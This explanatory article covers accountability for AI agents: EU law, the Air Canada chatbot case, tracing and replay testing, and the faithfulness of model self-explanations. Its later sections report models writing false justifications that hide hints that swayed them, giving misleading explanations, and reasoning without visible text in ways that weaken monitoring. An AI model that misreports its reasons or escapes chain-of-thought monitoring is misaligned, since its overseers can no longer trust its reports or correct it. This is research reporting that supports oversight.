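Article 86 still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers three sections of the third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those for Annex III start on 2 December 2027, so a rejected job applicant probably can't rely on it before then.

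If a high-risk system was already in use before the new dates, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for older systems could lead to disputes about agents, whose prompts and models change often. An operator that claims it would need to show from its record of changes that none was significant.

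Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording does not clearly require an account of the model's internal computations. The shop could tell an applicant that the agent ranked 200 applications by experience and language skills, that a recruiter read the top 30, and that theirs came 74th because they had not mentioned any French. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which is a harder test to meet. If the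 shop had only told the agent to "pick the best candidates", it would struggle to name the main elements, so an operator has to consider Article 86 when it designs the agent's task.

The right may have less effect than its supporters hope. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

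Authorities can also demand information, and operators of high-risk systems must cooperate with the authorities that supervise them. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can get documents through the supervising authority, which may request them from the operator. Operators have to keep only the logs under their control. If a platform keeps the logs and the contract gives the operator no access, the operator may comply with the Act and still be unable to explain what the agent did.

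In 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Elsayed and Jones cite it, among other works, on the risk of cascading effects, in which an error grows as it passes from one agent to the next. Such a framework can help a company decide what to record, but it does not by itself give a customer a right to an explanation.

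The shop's customer can still bring an ordinary legal claim, as an Air Canada passenger did. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, because the airline's web page ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied in time, and was offered only a 200 dollar coupon.

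In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

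The tribunal found the airline liable without learning why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, so an operator can be liable for a message that nobody can explain. The airline relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so that defence failed. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about 380 dollars per flight. It also provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. If it had kept records of the chatbot's instructions and tests, it could at least have argued that it had been careful.

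Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision, and its weight elsewhere is limited. The case was also about wrong information that a customer relied on. The customer with the coffee machine would more likely argue that the shop owed the refund anyway, and then the agent's reasons might not matter.

### Blame without control

The head of customer service might reasonably object that she can't see inside the model, the supplier can change it, and the company wants her name on the result. Bell made a similar complaint on the conference panel. Non-technical managers sometimes want her both to make AI easy for them and to own the risk, and she said that "those two can't coexist". Elsayed and Jones heard that regulators want the organisation that deploys an agent to be responsible for it, and that these organisations find it hard to oversee every agent and decision.

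Part of the answer is that the owner is responsible for her own decisions. The tribunal asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, not whether anyone could have predicted the chatbot's sentence. The head of customer service decides whether the agent may send refusals unchecked and whether it keeps running after the third complaint. She can explain both decisions without knowing how the model works internally. Holding her responsible is fair only if she really makes those decisions.

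Contract terms can give her more control. The shop could ask its suppliers for a fixed model version, notice before changes, access to logs, and help within a few days when something goes wrong. A small shop has little power to negotiate with OpenAI or HubSpot, but it can choose between products. For example, nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among models from different providers.

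EU law helps a little here. The company behind a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers, including the model's supplier, on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendment, the Act's fines cover breaches of this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. An operator that buys the finished product isn't part of the agreement. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must normally hand over documentation and explain known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. A shop that wants to build a hiring agent on a general-purpose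 product would do well to check the terms for such an exclusion first.

Better disclosure by suppliers would help an owner choose a product and know its common faults, but I doubt it would do much to explain a single decision. Claude Code was the only agent in the Index with public information on all eight safety points, yet a few months later its users could not tell which of three changes had made it worse.

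I think narrower permissions are the best reply, because the shop can introduce them without anyone's consent. If the agent can approve refunds up to 200 euros but must send every refusal to staff, its owner knows the worst it can do with a refund request. If 300 of the shop's 2,000 monthly requests end in a proposed refusal, and each takes three minutes to check, checking takes 15 hours of staff time a month. Shadman Zafar, who runs an investment firm and spoke on the same panel as Bell, would object that having people approve decisions one by one creates a false sense of security. He calls the practice "the French fries of AI governance" and would rather have people design the limits and watch how the agent behaves within them. He has a point about reviewers who click "approve" 300 times without reading, so the shop should occasionally include a refusal it knows to be wrong and see whether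 anyone catches it.

Some agents, such as one that reads a manager's email and acts on it, are useful only because they have broad permissions. Even with limits, the owner of such an agent can't fully describe its risk in advance. If the company wants the agent anyway, a senior manager with the power to refuse should accept that risk in writing, and the inventory should list that manager as the owner instead of whoever set the agent up.

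## Recording a run and testing what caused an action

The head of customer service still has to tell one customer why the agent refused to refund a coffee machine. The configuration snapshot shows which rules the agent had that Tuesday. She needs a trace of the run to see what the agent did with those rules, and she has to rerun the case many times to find out why it refused.

### What a trace has to contain

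The harness has to record each step as it happens, because nobody can recover a discarded database result later. A useful trace of the refusal might look like this.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:08:02 | The customer asks for a refund on order 5518 and attaches two photos |
| 14:08:05 | Configuration: dated model version, prompt version 41, refund rules version 12, policy card version 8 with refunds up to 200 euros |
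| 14:08:09 | The agent calls the order database. Result: coffee machine, 150 euros, delivered nine days ago, two earlier refunds to this customer this year |
| 14:09:01 | The agent searches the help pages. Result: the returns page for Austria, with its full text |
| 14:09:52 | The model writes a refusal |
| 14:10:03 | The harness sends the refusal. The configuration requires no approval |

The trace needs the results of the tool calls as well as the calls themselves. If it recorded only that the agent had consulted the order database, the shop could not tell whether the database had returned the right delivery date. The trace also needs the text of the help page, not just a link, since the web editor may have corrected the page by Friday. The permissions belong in the trace because they show what else the agent could have done. Here it could have paid the 150 euros, so no limit forced it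 to refuse.

Once the shop starts sending refusals to staff, the trace also has to cover the reviewer. A TechTarget article distinguishes an audit trail, which covers who did what and when, from a decision trail, which also preserves the evidence, the software's interpretation of it and what the reviewer saw. Its main example is hiring, where a recruiter makes the final choice but may have read only a software-written summary. A member of the shop's staff could easily approve a refusal in the same way, on a screen with the words "item damaged" and no photos. Anyone who later found only the click in the log would assume that a person had checked the damage. The shop should therefore store what the screen showed and whether the reviewer opened the photos.

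If other agents took part, the trace should name each of them and whoever gave them the task. Tallam notes that existing access-control software usually records only one member of this chain of delegation, typically the most recent caller. Tallam's architecture keeps the whole chain and makes the record tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A common way to do this is to include the hash of each entry in the next one. Anyone who edits an entry then has to recalculate every later hash, and an auditor who received the original last hash will see that it no longer matches. Tallam could reconstruct the evidence in every trial of the core software, but these trials tested Tallam's own code, not an agent at work.

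The shop can't rely on its provider to keep this record. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that checks some customers' agents for actions that depart from the user's instructions, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that an alert only means someone should review the agent's actions, that it may give no reason, and that the alerts are not a complete audit history. The check runs alongside the agent, so the agent may finish an action before an alert arrives. OpenAI tells customers to keep the request numbers, tool calls and their own records, which they need to match an alert to a case.

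### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for recording what it does, so that a company can switch monitoring tools without rewriting its programs. A trace consists of spans, each of which covers one timed operation and has named attributes. For an agent, a span named `invoke_agent` covers a whole turn, and the spans for model calls, searches and tool calls are nested inside it. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, documents traces with this structure in *Tracing*, where approvals are also spans inside the turn.

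OpenTelemetry defines the attributes in two documents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The April 2026 versions cover the shop's needs as follows.

| What the shop needs | Attribute | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| The model it asked for and the model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, where available |
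| The agent's version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, where available |
| The system prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| The messages to the model and its replies | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| The tool that the agent called | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes |
| What the agent sent to the tool, and the result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
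| The pages that a search returned | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No |
| Permissions, approvals and the reviewer's screen | None | The shop has to add its own |

With the default settings, the shop would learn that the agent had called the order database, searched the help pages and written a reply of a certain length, but not what the call, the search or the reply contained. Even if the shop switches on the attribute for search results, the convention specifies only each page's identifier and a relevance score, so the shop has to save the text separately.

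Products that follow the conventions can differ in what they keep. Among the agent frameworks Cloudflare supports, Think stores no messages or tool results unless the developer asks for them, while Flue stores all of them unless the developer turns this off. An operator should look at a real trace before launch to check that it contains the text needed to investigate a complaint.

The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a company that sells a database for such records, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.40 added a span for searches, and version 1.41 added one for workflows. OpenTelemetry told makers of older recording software to keep their existing names unless the operator opts in, so two tools in the same company may use different names for the same thing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*,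 reports that the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not published a release there by 21 August. Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells a gateway through which firms route their calls to models, adds that a gateway records only what passes through it. It would miss a tool that the agent runs on its own machine.

Providers are adopting the format anyway. In October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a feature that sends traces from its platform to customers' own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Connecting each new framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes an experiment in which a team of agents does much of the work and engineers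 review the result. A small company will probably choose a framework that someone has already connected.

### Privacy, storage and reading time

OpenTelemetry leaves the text out by default because it is sensitive and often large. Refund conversations contain addresses and phone numbers, and customers sometimes explain a late return by describing an illness. For agents in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. The shop's engineers could then see every run's timings and errors, while only a few named people could open the conversations. OpenTelemetry has not yet standardized how to write the reference.

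Masking names and addresses before storage reduces the risk further, but it can also remove evidence of what caused an action. If the agent refused because it misread a delivery address as a foreign one, a trace without addresses won't show that. It's safer to keep the full text under strict access rules for as long as customers can complain, and then delete it.

Storage is cheap for a small operator. If each run makes ten calls to the model and each call sends 80 kilobytes of text, much of it repeated from earlier calls, a run takes up 800 kilobytes. The shop's 2,000 monthly requests would then take up 1.6 gigabytes, while a million runs a month would take up 800 gigabytes. Large operators therefore often keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to spot slow tools but doesn't help them investigate a complaint about a run outside the sample. OpenTelemetry advises software that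 saves the text separately from the trace to do so whether or not the run is in the sample.

Reading the traces is the larger expense. At ten minutes each, all 2,000 would take 333 hours a month, so staff will read only the traces behind complaints and a small random selection of the others.

### Order and cause

In the trace, the agent fetches the Austrian returns page and refuses less than a minute later. The agent had also just learned of the customer's two earlier refunds, and someone had recently added a prompt instruction to be careful with customers who request refunds repeatedly. The page, the earlier refunds and the instruction could each have contributed to the refusal, and the trace doesn't show which of them did.

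The trace helps rule out some possible causes. A page that the agent fetched after writing the refusal can't have caused it, and neither can a rule that never reached the model. Wang points out that spans record the steps of a run but not the model's private reasoning. The trace may also include reasons the model gave in writing, but those need checking.

### Replaying the refusal

A replay test changes one part of the configuration and measures how much the behaviour changes. The shop runs the customer's request many times with the configuration as it was, then as many times with one part removed. The effect of that part is

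P(refusal | configuration) − P(refusal | configuration without the part)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The shop can't observe these probabilities directly, but it can estimate them from the share of replays that end in a refusal.

For example, the agent refuses in 34 of 50 replays (68%) with the full configuration and in 6 of 50 (12%) without the new line about repeat refunds. The line raises the refusal rate by an estimated 56 percentage points.

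Another 50 replays would give slightly different counts, so the estimate needs a margin of error. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). Here it is √(0.68 × 0.32/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50), or about 0.08. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 16 points, to either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 40 to 72 points. Even at 40 points, the line has a large effect on this request.

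This describes repeated runs, but the customer wants to know about one. If the line never makes the agent more willing to pay, 56 of every 68 refusals, or about 82%, would not have happened without it. The refusal that Tuesday was probably one of them, but the shop can't prove it because the agent sometimes refuses this request without the line.

The shop should also record what the agent did when it didn't refuse. If the agent mostly passes the case to staff in the replays without the line, the line explains why it refused instead of passing the case on, and something else explains why it didn't pay.

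The shop can't learn much about other customers from fifty replays of one request. To find out how many of them the line affected, it has to replay a varied set of recorded requests, including some from customers with no earlier refunds, whom the line may not have affected.

### Why small effects go unseen

A 56-point effect is easy to detect, but most prompt changes have much smaller effects, and halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The table assumes that the agent handles 70% of test cases correctly before the change. It uses the usual standards of 80% power, meaning a test detects a real difference four times in five, and a 5% two-sided test, meaning it reports a difference one time in twenty when there is none.

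| Fall in the success rate | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| From 70% to 50% | About 90 |
| From 70% to 60% | About 350 |
| From 70% to 65% | About 1,370 |
| From 70% to 67% | About 3,760 |

With 50 runs per version, the shop could reliably detect only a fall of about 27 percentage points or more. If it removes a line, runs 50 replays and finds no clear difference, it has ruled out only a large effect. The test could easily miss a three-point fall, which would affect 60 of the shop's 2,000 monthly requests.

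Whether a team can afford a test of this size depends on the cost of each run. The last row requires about 7,500 runs for the two versions together, which costs 750 euros at ten cents a run. For a coding agent that costs five euros per task, the same test costs over 37,000 euros, and teams will often ship the change without knowing its effect. Anthropic found its 3% drop only after a public complaint led it to remove prompt lines one by one.

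### What can spoil the test

Chance can mislead the shop even with enough runs. An engineer who doesn't know where to look might remove each of 40 prompt lines in turn. At the 5% level, about two harmless lines would look responsible by chance. The shop should treat such results as tentative and test them again with fresh replays. Setting a seed, a number that steers the model's random choices, doesn't solve the problem because, according to OpenTelemetry's description, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely.

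Other conditions may also have changed since Tuesday. If the shop has since paid the customer, the order database now lists the coffee machine as refunded, and every replay will end in a refusal for that reason. The harness puts today's date in the prompt, so a return that was on time may now look late. The replays must also not use the real payment service, or the shop could refund the same machine 44 times. Replays avoid these problems if they give the agent the recorded results and date and replace the payment service with a stand-in.

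Recorded results cover only the calls that the agent made the first time. If the agent takes a new path in a replay and requests a page that isn't in the trace, the shop needs a copy of the help pages as they were on the day of the original run. The shop could avoid this by starting each replay just before the refusal, with everything up to that point fixed. But then it would miss any effect that the line had earlier in the run, such as leading the agent to look up the customer's previous refunds.

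Removing a line also shortens the prompt and shifts the text after it. A careful tester therefore adds a version that replaces the line with a harmless sentence of the same length. If refusals drop in that version too, the line's wording caused them, rather than the presence of a line there.

Causes can also work together. Suppose the shop now tests the Austrian page as well, and gets these counts of refusals in 50 replays.

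| | Austrian page in the results | Austrian page removed |
|---|---|---|
| Line about repeat refunds in the prompt | 34 | 9 |
| Line removed | 6 | 5 |

Removing the line lowers the refusal rate by 56 points and removing the page lowers it by 50, but removing both lowers it by 58 rather than 106. The agent refuses often only when it has both, so it makes no sense to call the line 53% responsible and the page 47%. The shop can stop most of the refusals by fixing either one.

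Removing one part at a time can miss a cause that appears in two places. If the same outdated deadline is in both the prompt and the rules file, removing either copy changes nothing, because the agent still reads the other. An engineer testing this way would wrongly conclude that neither copy matters. Removing parts in pairs would catch this, but ten parts make 45 pairs, so it helps to search the files for duplicates first.

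Finally, the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. Comparing Tuesday's logs with today's replays would then confuse the effect of the new model with the effect of the prompt. The shop should alternate between the two versions of the prompt, so that a change in the model affects both equally. The result then holds for the current model. If the name of the model that answered differs from the one in Tuesday's trace, the shop can only guess that the old model reacted to the line in the same way. The shop can also check whether the full configuration still produces the refusal. If it does so in only 1 of 50 replays, either the original refusal was a rare accident or the replay differs from the original run in some unnoticed way.

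### Automated failure attribution

The refund run has six entries, but a coding agent may take hundreds of steps and a team of agents more, which is too many to remove one at a time. Several research groups have tried having a language model read the trace of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure.

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best result for identifying the right step was 14.2%. Patronus AI released TRAIL the same year, with 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and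 the type of error right only 11% of the time.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's scores would probably be higher. The methods have improved too. AgentRx, which Microsoft researchers published in 2026 with 115 annotated failures, derives checks from the tool descriptions and the operator's policies, applies them to each step, and gives a model the list of violations to judge. It located the decisive step more often than earlier methods. Chaduvula and colleagues used a similar checklist on airline customer service. Models seem to diagnose failures better when they have specific rules to check each step against, which is another reason for operators to write their rules precisely.

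These methods only identify a possible cause. Calling an error decisive is a claim about what would have happened without it, and a model that reads a trace estimates this without testing it. The operator can test it by correcting the suspected step in the recorded run and letting the agent continue from there 50 times. If the agent still fails as often, the cause is somewhere else.

Failure attribution also depends on somebody knowing that the run failed. The coffee machine run ended with a polite message and no error, so nobody at the shop would have sent it for analysis if the customer hadn't complained.

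### The prompt or the model

Without the new line, the agent still refuses in 6 of 50 replays. The shop wants to know whether those refusals come from something it can edit or from the model.

Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose a rule for such cases. They divide an agent into a foundational layer, which includes the model's architecture, memory and representations, and a modulation layer, which includes its role, objectives, interactions and rules. A behaviour that persists when someone changes the prompts, roles, objectives and constraints probably comes from the foundational layer, while one that shifts with them probably comes from the modulation layer. They also allow for behaviour that comes from both layers together, as in the shop's case, where a model reacts badly to one combination of text.

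The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Zhang and colleagues warn of superficial alignment, where new rules make an agent's outputs acceptable while the underlying distortion remains. If the shop's model tends to treat customers as less trustworthy when they have returned things before, a sentence in the prompt might suppress this in the requests the shop tests but not in others. An operator can't retrain a rented model, but it can choose a different one or send the decision to staff.

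The framework needs more work before it can serve as a procedure. The business school researchers behind it argue for it without testing it on any agent. A tester would need a threshold for "persists" and enough replays to check it. A behaviour can also persist because the tester never changed the part responsible. If the shop rewrote its prompt five times and the remaining refusals stayed at 12%, the cause could equally be the model or a harness that drops one of the photos every time. The two layers also overlap. Zhang and colleagues list the context window, the text the model can take in at once, as part of the foundation, but they list context length and retrieval among the things that modulate behaviour. When an agent loses track of a delivery date, it's unclear from the framework which layer to check.

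A more direct test is to change only the model. If a second model also refuses in 6 of 50 replays, the shop should suspect its own files, tools and harness. If it refuses in none, the first model is involved, but the difference is small enough that the shop should run more replays before paying to switch.

### Explanations computed from rules

For some agents, none of this is necessary. Merhout and Inclezan's roster program explains an assignment by the penalties the alternative would incur, and it can answer most questions with a single extra run. In their example, a user asks why a nurse named Zelda has Saturday 3 February off. The program adds a constraint that she can't have that day off and draws up the best roster it can. The new roster incurs a penalty of 3 for breaking the rule that Zelda's first day off should be a Saturday, and the program prints that rule as the reason.

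In their second example, the user asks why another nurse, Howard, who has no preferences, isn't on the day shift on 8 February. To answer, the program has to search a huge number of rosters. It stops after five seconds, before the search is finished, and uses the last roster it found, in which a nurse named Yanni works a night against her wishes. It then reports that every possible schedule with Howard on the day shift would violate a policy, which an unfinished search can't establish. The program adds a note that other schedules may break different policies, and Merhout and Inclezan expect those to carry about the same penalty. But a schedule with no penalty might exist, and then the stated reason would be wrong, even though the agent runs entirely on formal rules.

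They showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found each of them clear on first reading, and five wanted more information about Howard's. They asked whether the explanations were understandable, so the answers don't show whether people would have noticed the flaw in one of them.

Parts of the shop agent's decisions can work the way the roster program does. The policy card's rule on order totals is formal, so when a customer asks why the refund for two toasters went to staff, the payment software can report that the total was 240 euros and that the agent could pay only up to 200. The answer will be the same every time and doesn't require a model. The rule language that Merhout and Inclezan use can express obligations and exceptions as well as permissions. If the shop wrote the duty to pay for valid returns in that language, software could identify the rule whenever a refusal breaks it.

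To apply the rule, though, the software has to determine whether the return is valid. It can check the delivery date, but if the agent judges from two photos whether a coffee machine is damaged, there is no rule or penalty to look up. For that part of the decision, the shop still has to run the case 50 times with a different photo.

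## What the agent says about its own reasons

The head of customer service will probably just ask the agent why it refused before anyone sets up 50 replays with a different photo. If it replies that the photos showed damage to the water tank, she will have something to tell the customer, but she can't know from the reply alone whether the photos influenced the refusal.

An agent can give its reasons before it acts or afterwards. Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. The reply to a later question such as hers is a self-explanation, though many researchers also use that term for the chain of thought. The chain of thought was part of the model's input when it wrote the refusal, so it may have helped cause the refusal. The later reply can only describe the refusal, and the model has to work out the reasons from the saved conversation. If the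 harness kept the messages but dropped the Austrian help page, the model will have to explain the refusal without the page. If the provider has replaced the model since Tuesday, a different model will be explaining what the old one did.

### How much of the reasoning an operator can see

An operator can always ask an agent to explain its actions, but the provider decides how much of the agent's chain of thought the operator can see. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what three providers documented in May 2026.

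| Provider | What the operator gets |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on a display setting. For the Fable and Mythos models the default is nothing |
| OpenAI | A summary, plus a count of the tokens (short pieces of text) that the reasoning took |
| Google | A view of the model's thinking beside the answer in its Agent Studio console |

A shop that built its agent on a Fable model and left the display setting at its default would have no reasoning in its traces. It should choose the setting before launch, because it probably can't recover the text after a complaint. If it chooses summaries, and the summary of Tuesday's reasoning doesn't mention the customer's earlier refunds, the shop can't tell whether the reasoning left them out or only the summary did.

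*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons why providers withhold a model's raw reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would give access to qualified outsiders such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but they don't include ordinary business customers. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has already read the raw reasoning of some companies' internal models under agreed terms.

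Even the full text can be hard to follow, because some models' reasoning has drifted away from standard English. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations next to the original reasoning, presumably to help readers understand it.

### Why written reasoning can mislead

Even if the shop gets the full text, and the text discusses the water tank at length before the refusal, it may not match what caused the decision. Davies and Bearman describe three such problems, each with its own test.

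| Problem | What it would mean for the refusal | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model was going to refuse anyway, and the discussion of damage only justifies it | Add a clue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the clue |
| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model to decide, but the words don't match the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning, and check whether performance drops as expected |
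| Hidden content | Particular word choices carry information that a human reader doesn't notice | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance drops |

No single test catches all three, and none of the three leading developers reports a full set of tests. An operator that sees only summaries of the agent's reasoning can't run the tests that require rewriting it.

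Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic researchers ran in April 2025. They gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

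Both models are old now, and the test may be too strict. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the clue test counted as faithful by other measures. In the shop's case, the prompt line about repeat refunds might lead the model to write at length about wear on the machine and never mention the line. People can disagree about whether that is unfaithful, but an engineer looking for the line to delete wouldn't find it in the reasoning.

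### Normalized Simulatability Gain

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In one of their tasks, a model decides from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same data who differs in one or two features, such as age. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer for the second patient. It makes one guess knowing only the first answer and another after also reading the explanation. The researchers ask the first model about the second patient and score both guesses against its answer.

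Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% also scores 0.30, because only 10 points were left to gain. An NSG of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

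The score is the net effect of helpful and misleading explanations. In 100 cases, the explanations might correct 14 of the predictor's wrong guesses and make 5 of its right ones wrong, which would also raise its number of correct guesses from 70 to 79.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior, with gains of 11% to 37% averaged over five predictors. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user.

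They also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was about 7% for the leading models and highest for the smallest ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

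The wider results don't fit well with reading that example as a model covering up a bias. When the task was to predict someone's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two people differed in education, but no more common if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the factors that matter most to the task. For the refund agent, those would be factors such as the item's condition, which the shop wants to know about.

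Explanations from other models were less useful for prediction, even when the other model was stronger and had given the same answer. So the shop shouldn't expect a better explanation of the refusal just from asking a more powerful model.

The study tested only yes/no judgements on rows from data tables. Judging whether a coffee machine looks damaged is roughly that kind of task, but an agent also decides which pages to fetch and when to stop, and the study didn't cover explanations of whole runs. An explanation can also help people predict behaviour without identifying its source. If the agent says that it is wary of customers who return things often, a colleague could use that to predict many of its refusals, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the wariness came from the prompt or from the model.

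A shop could use this method without special tools. An employee could take 40 past requests similar to the coffee machine request, guess what the agent would do with each, then read the agent's explanation of the refusal and guess again. If the second guesses are no better, the shop hasn't learned much from the explanation about how the agent decides.

### Doubts about the explanations and the tests

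In their July 2026 opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues call models' explanations of their own decisions highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They argue that a model writes an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached the decision. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. Because models tend to agree with users and sometimes invent things, an explanation can be coherent but wrong. Studies they cite found that a model's explanation often persuades people even when the model's answer is incorrect.

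Models could have no access to their own decisions and still explain their own behavior better than other models can, as Mayne found. A model that tends to give cholesterol a lot of weight will probably also tend to write that cholesterol matters, because the same training produced both habits. It could do this without being able to look back at a particular decision. In that case, self-explanations would be better evidence of an agent's general habits than of what happened in one run, which is what the head of customer service is asking about.

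Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove part of the input and check whether the answer changes. Models can give different answers to identical inputs and can react even to a missing comma. They may also keep the same answer after the relevant words are removed, because they rely on general knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues set prediction-based measures aside in a footnote, so their criticism doesn't directly address NSG, but some of it still applies. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per case from each model, so chance variation may account for some of the failed predictions. They avoided the problem of artificial inputs by using real records as comparison cases.

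In March 2026, Szeider's *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* tested whether a model's reports about itself change when only the surrounding wording changes. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With every tool call, the model had to rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One group of runs also had a tool that supposedly cleared the model's internal buffers and restored its "equilibrium". The tool had no effect on the task, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded.

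After using this tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had much less effect. Changing the tool's description alone produced the drop, and in two of the four models the drop persisted even after Szeider told them to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

Szeider makes no claim about whether models feel anything. The experiment tests reports of a state, so it doesn't show that models give false reasons for their actions. But operators rely on these reports, for example when a rule sends a case to staff if the model's reported confidence falls below 0.8. Szeider's result is a reason to check whether that score falls when the agent makes more mistakes, and whether it changes when someone rewrites a tool description in a more cheerful tone.

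### Models write down less of what they do

Reasoning text is most useful when a model needs to write its reasoning down to solve the task. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

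One of their tests used maths problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about 6. Deciding whether to accept a returned coffee machine is surely easier than these problems, so a model of this kind may not need to write anything before it refuses, and anything it does write could leave out most of what mattered to the decision.

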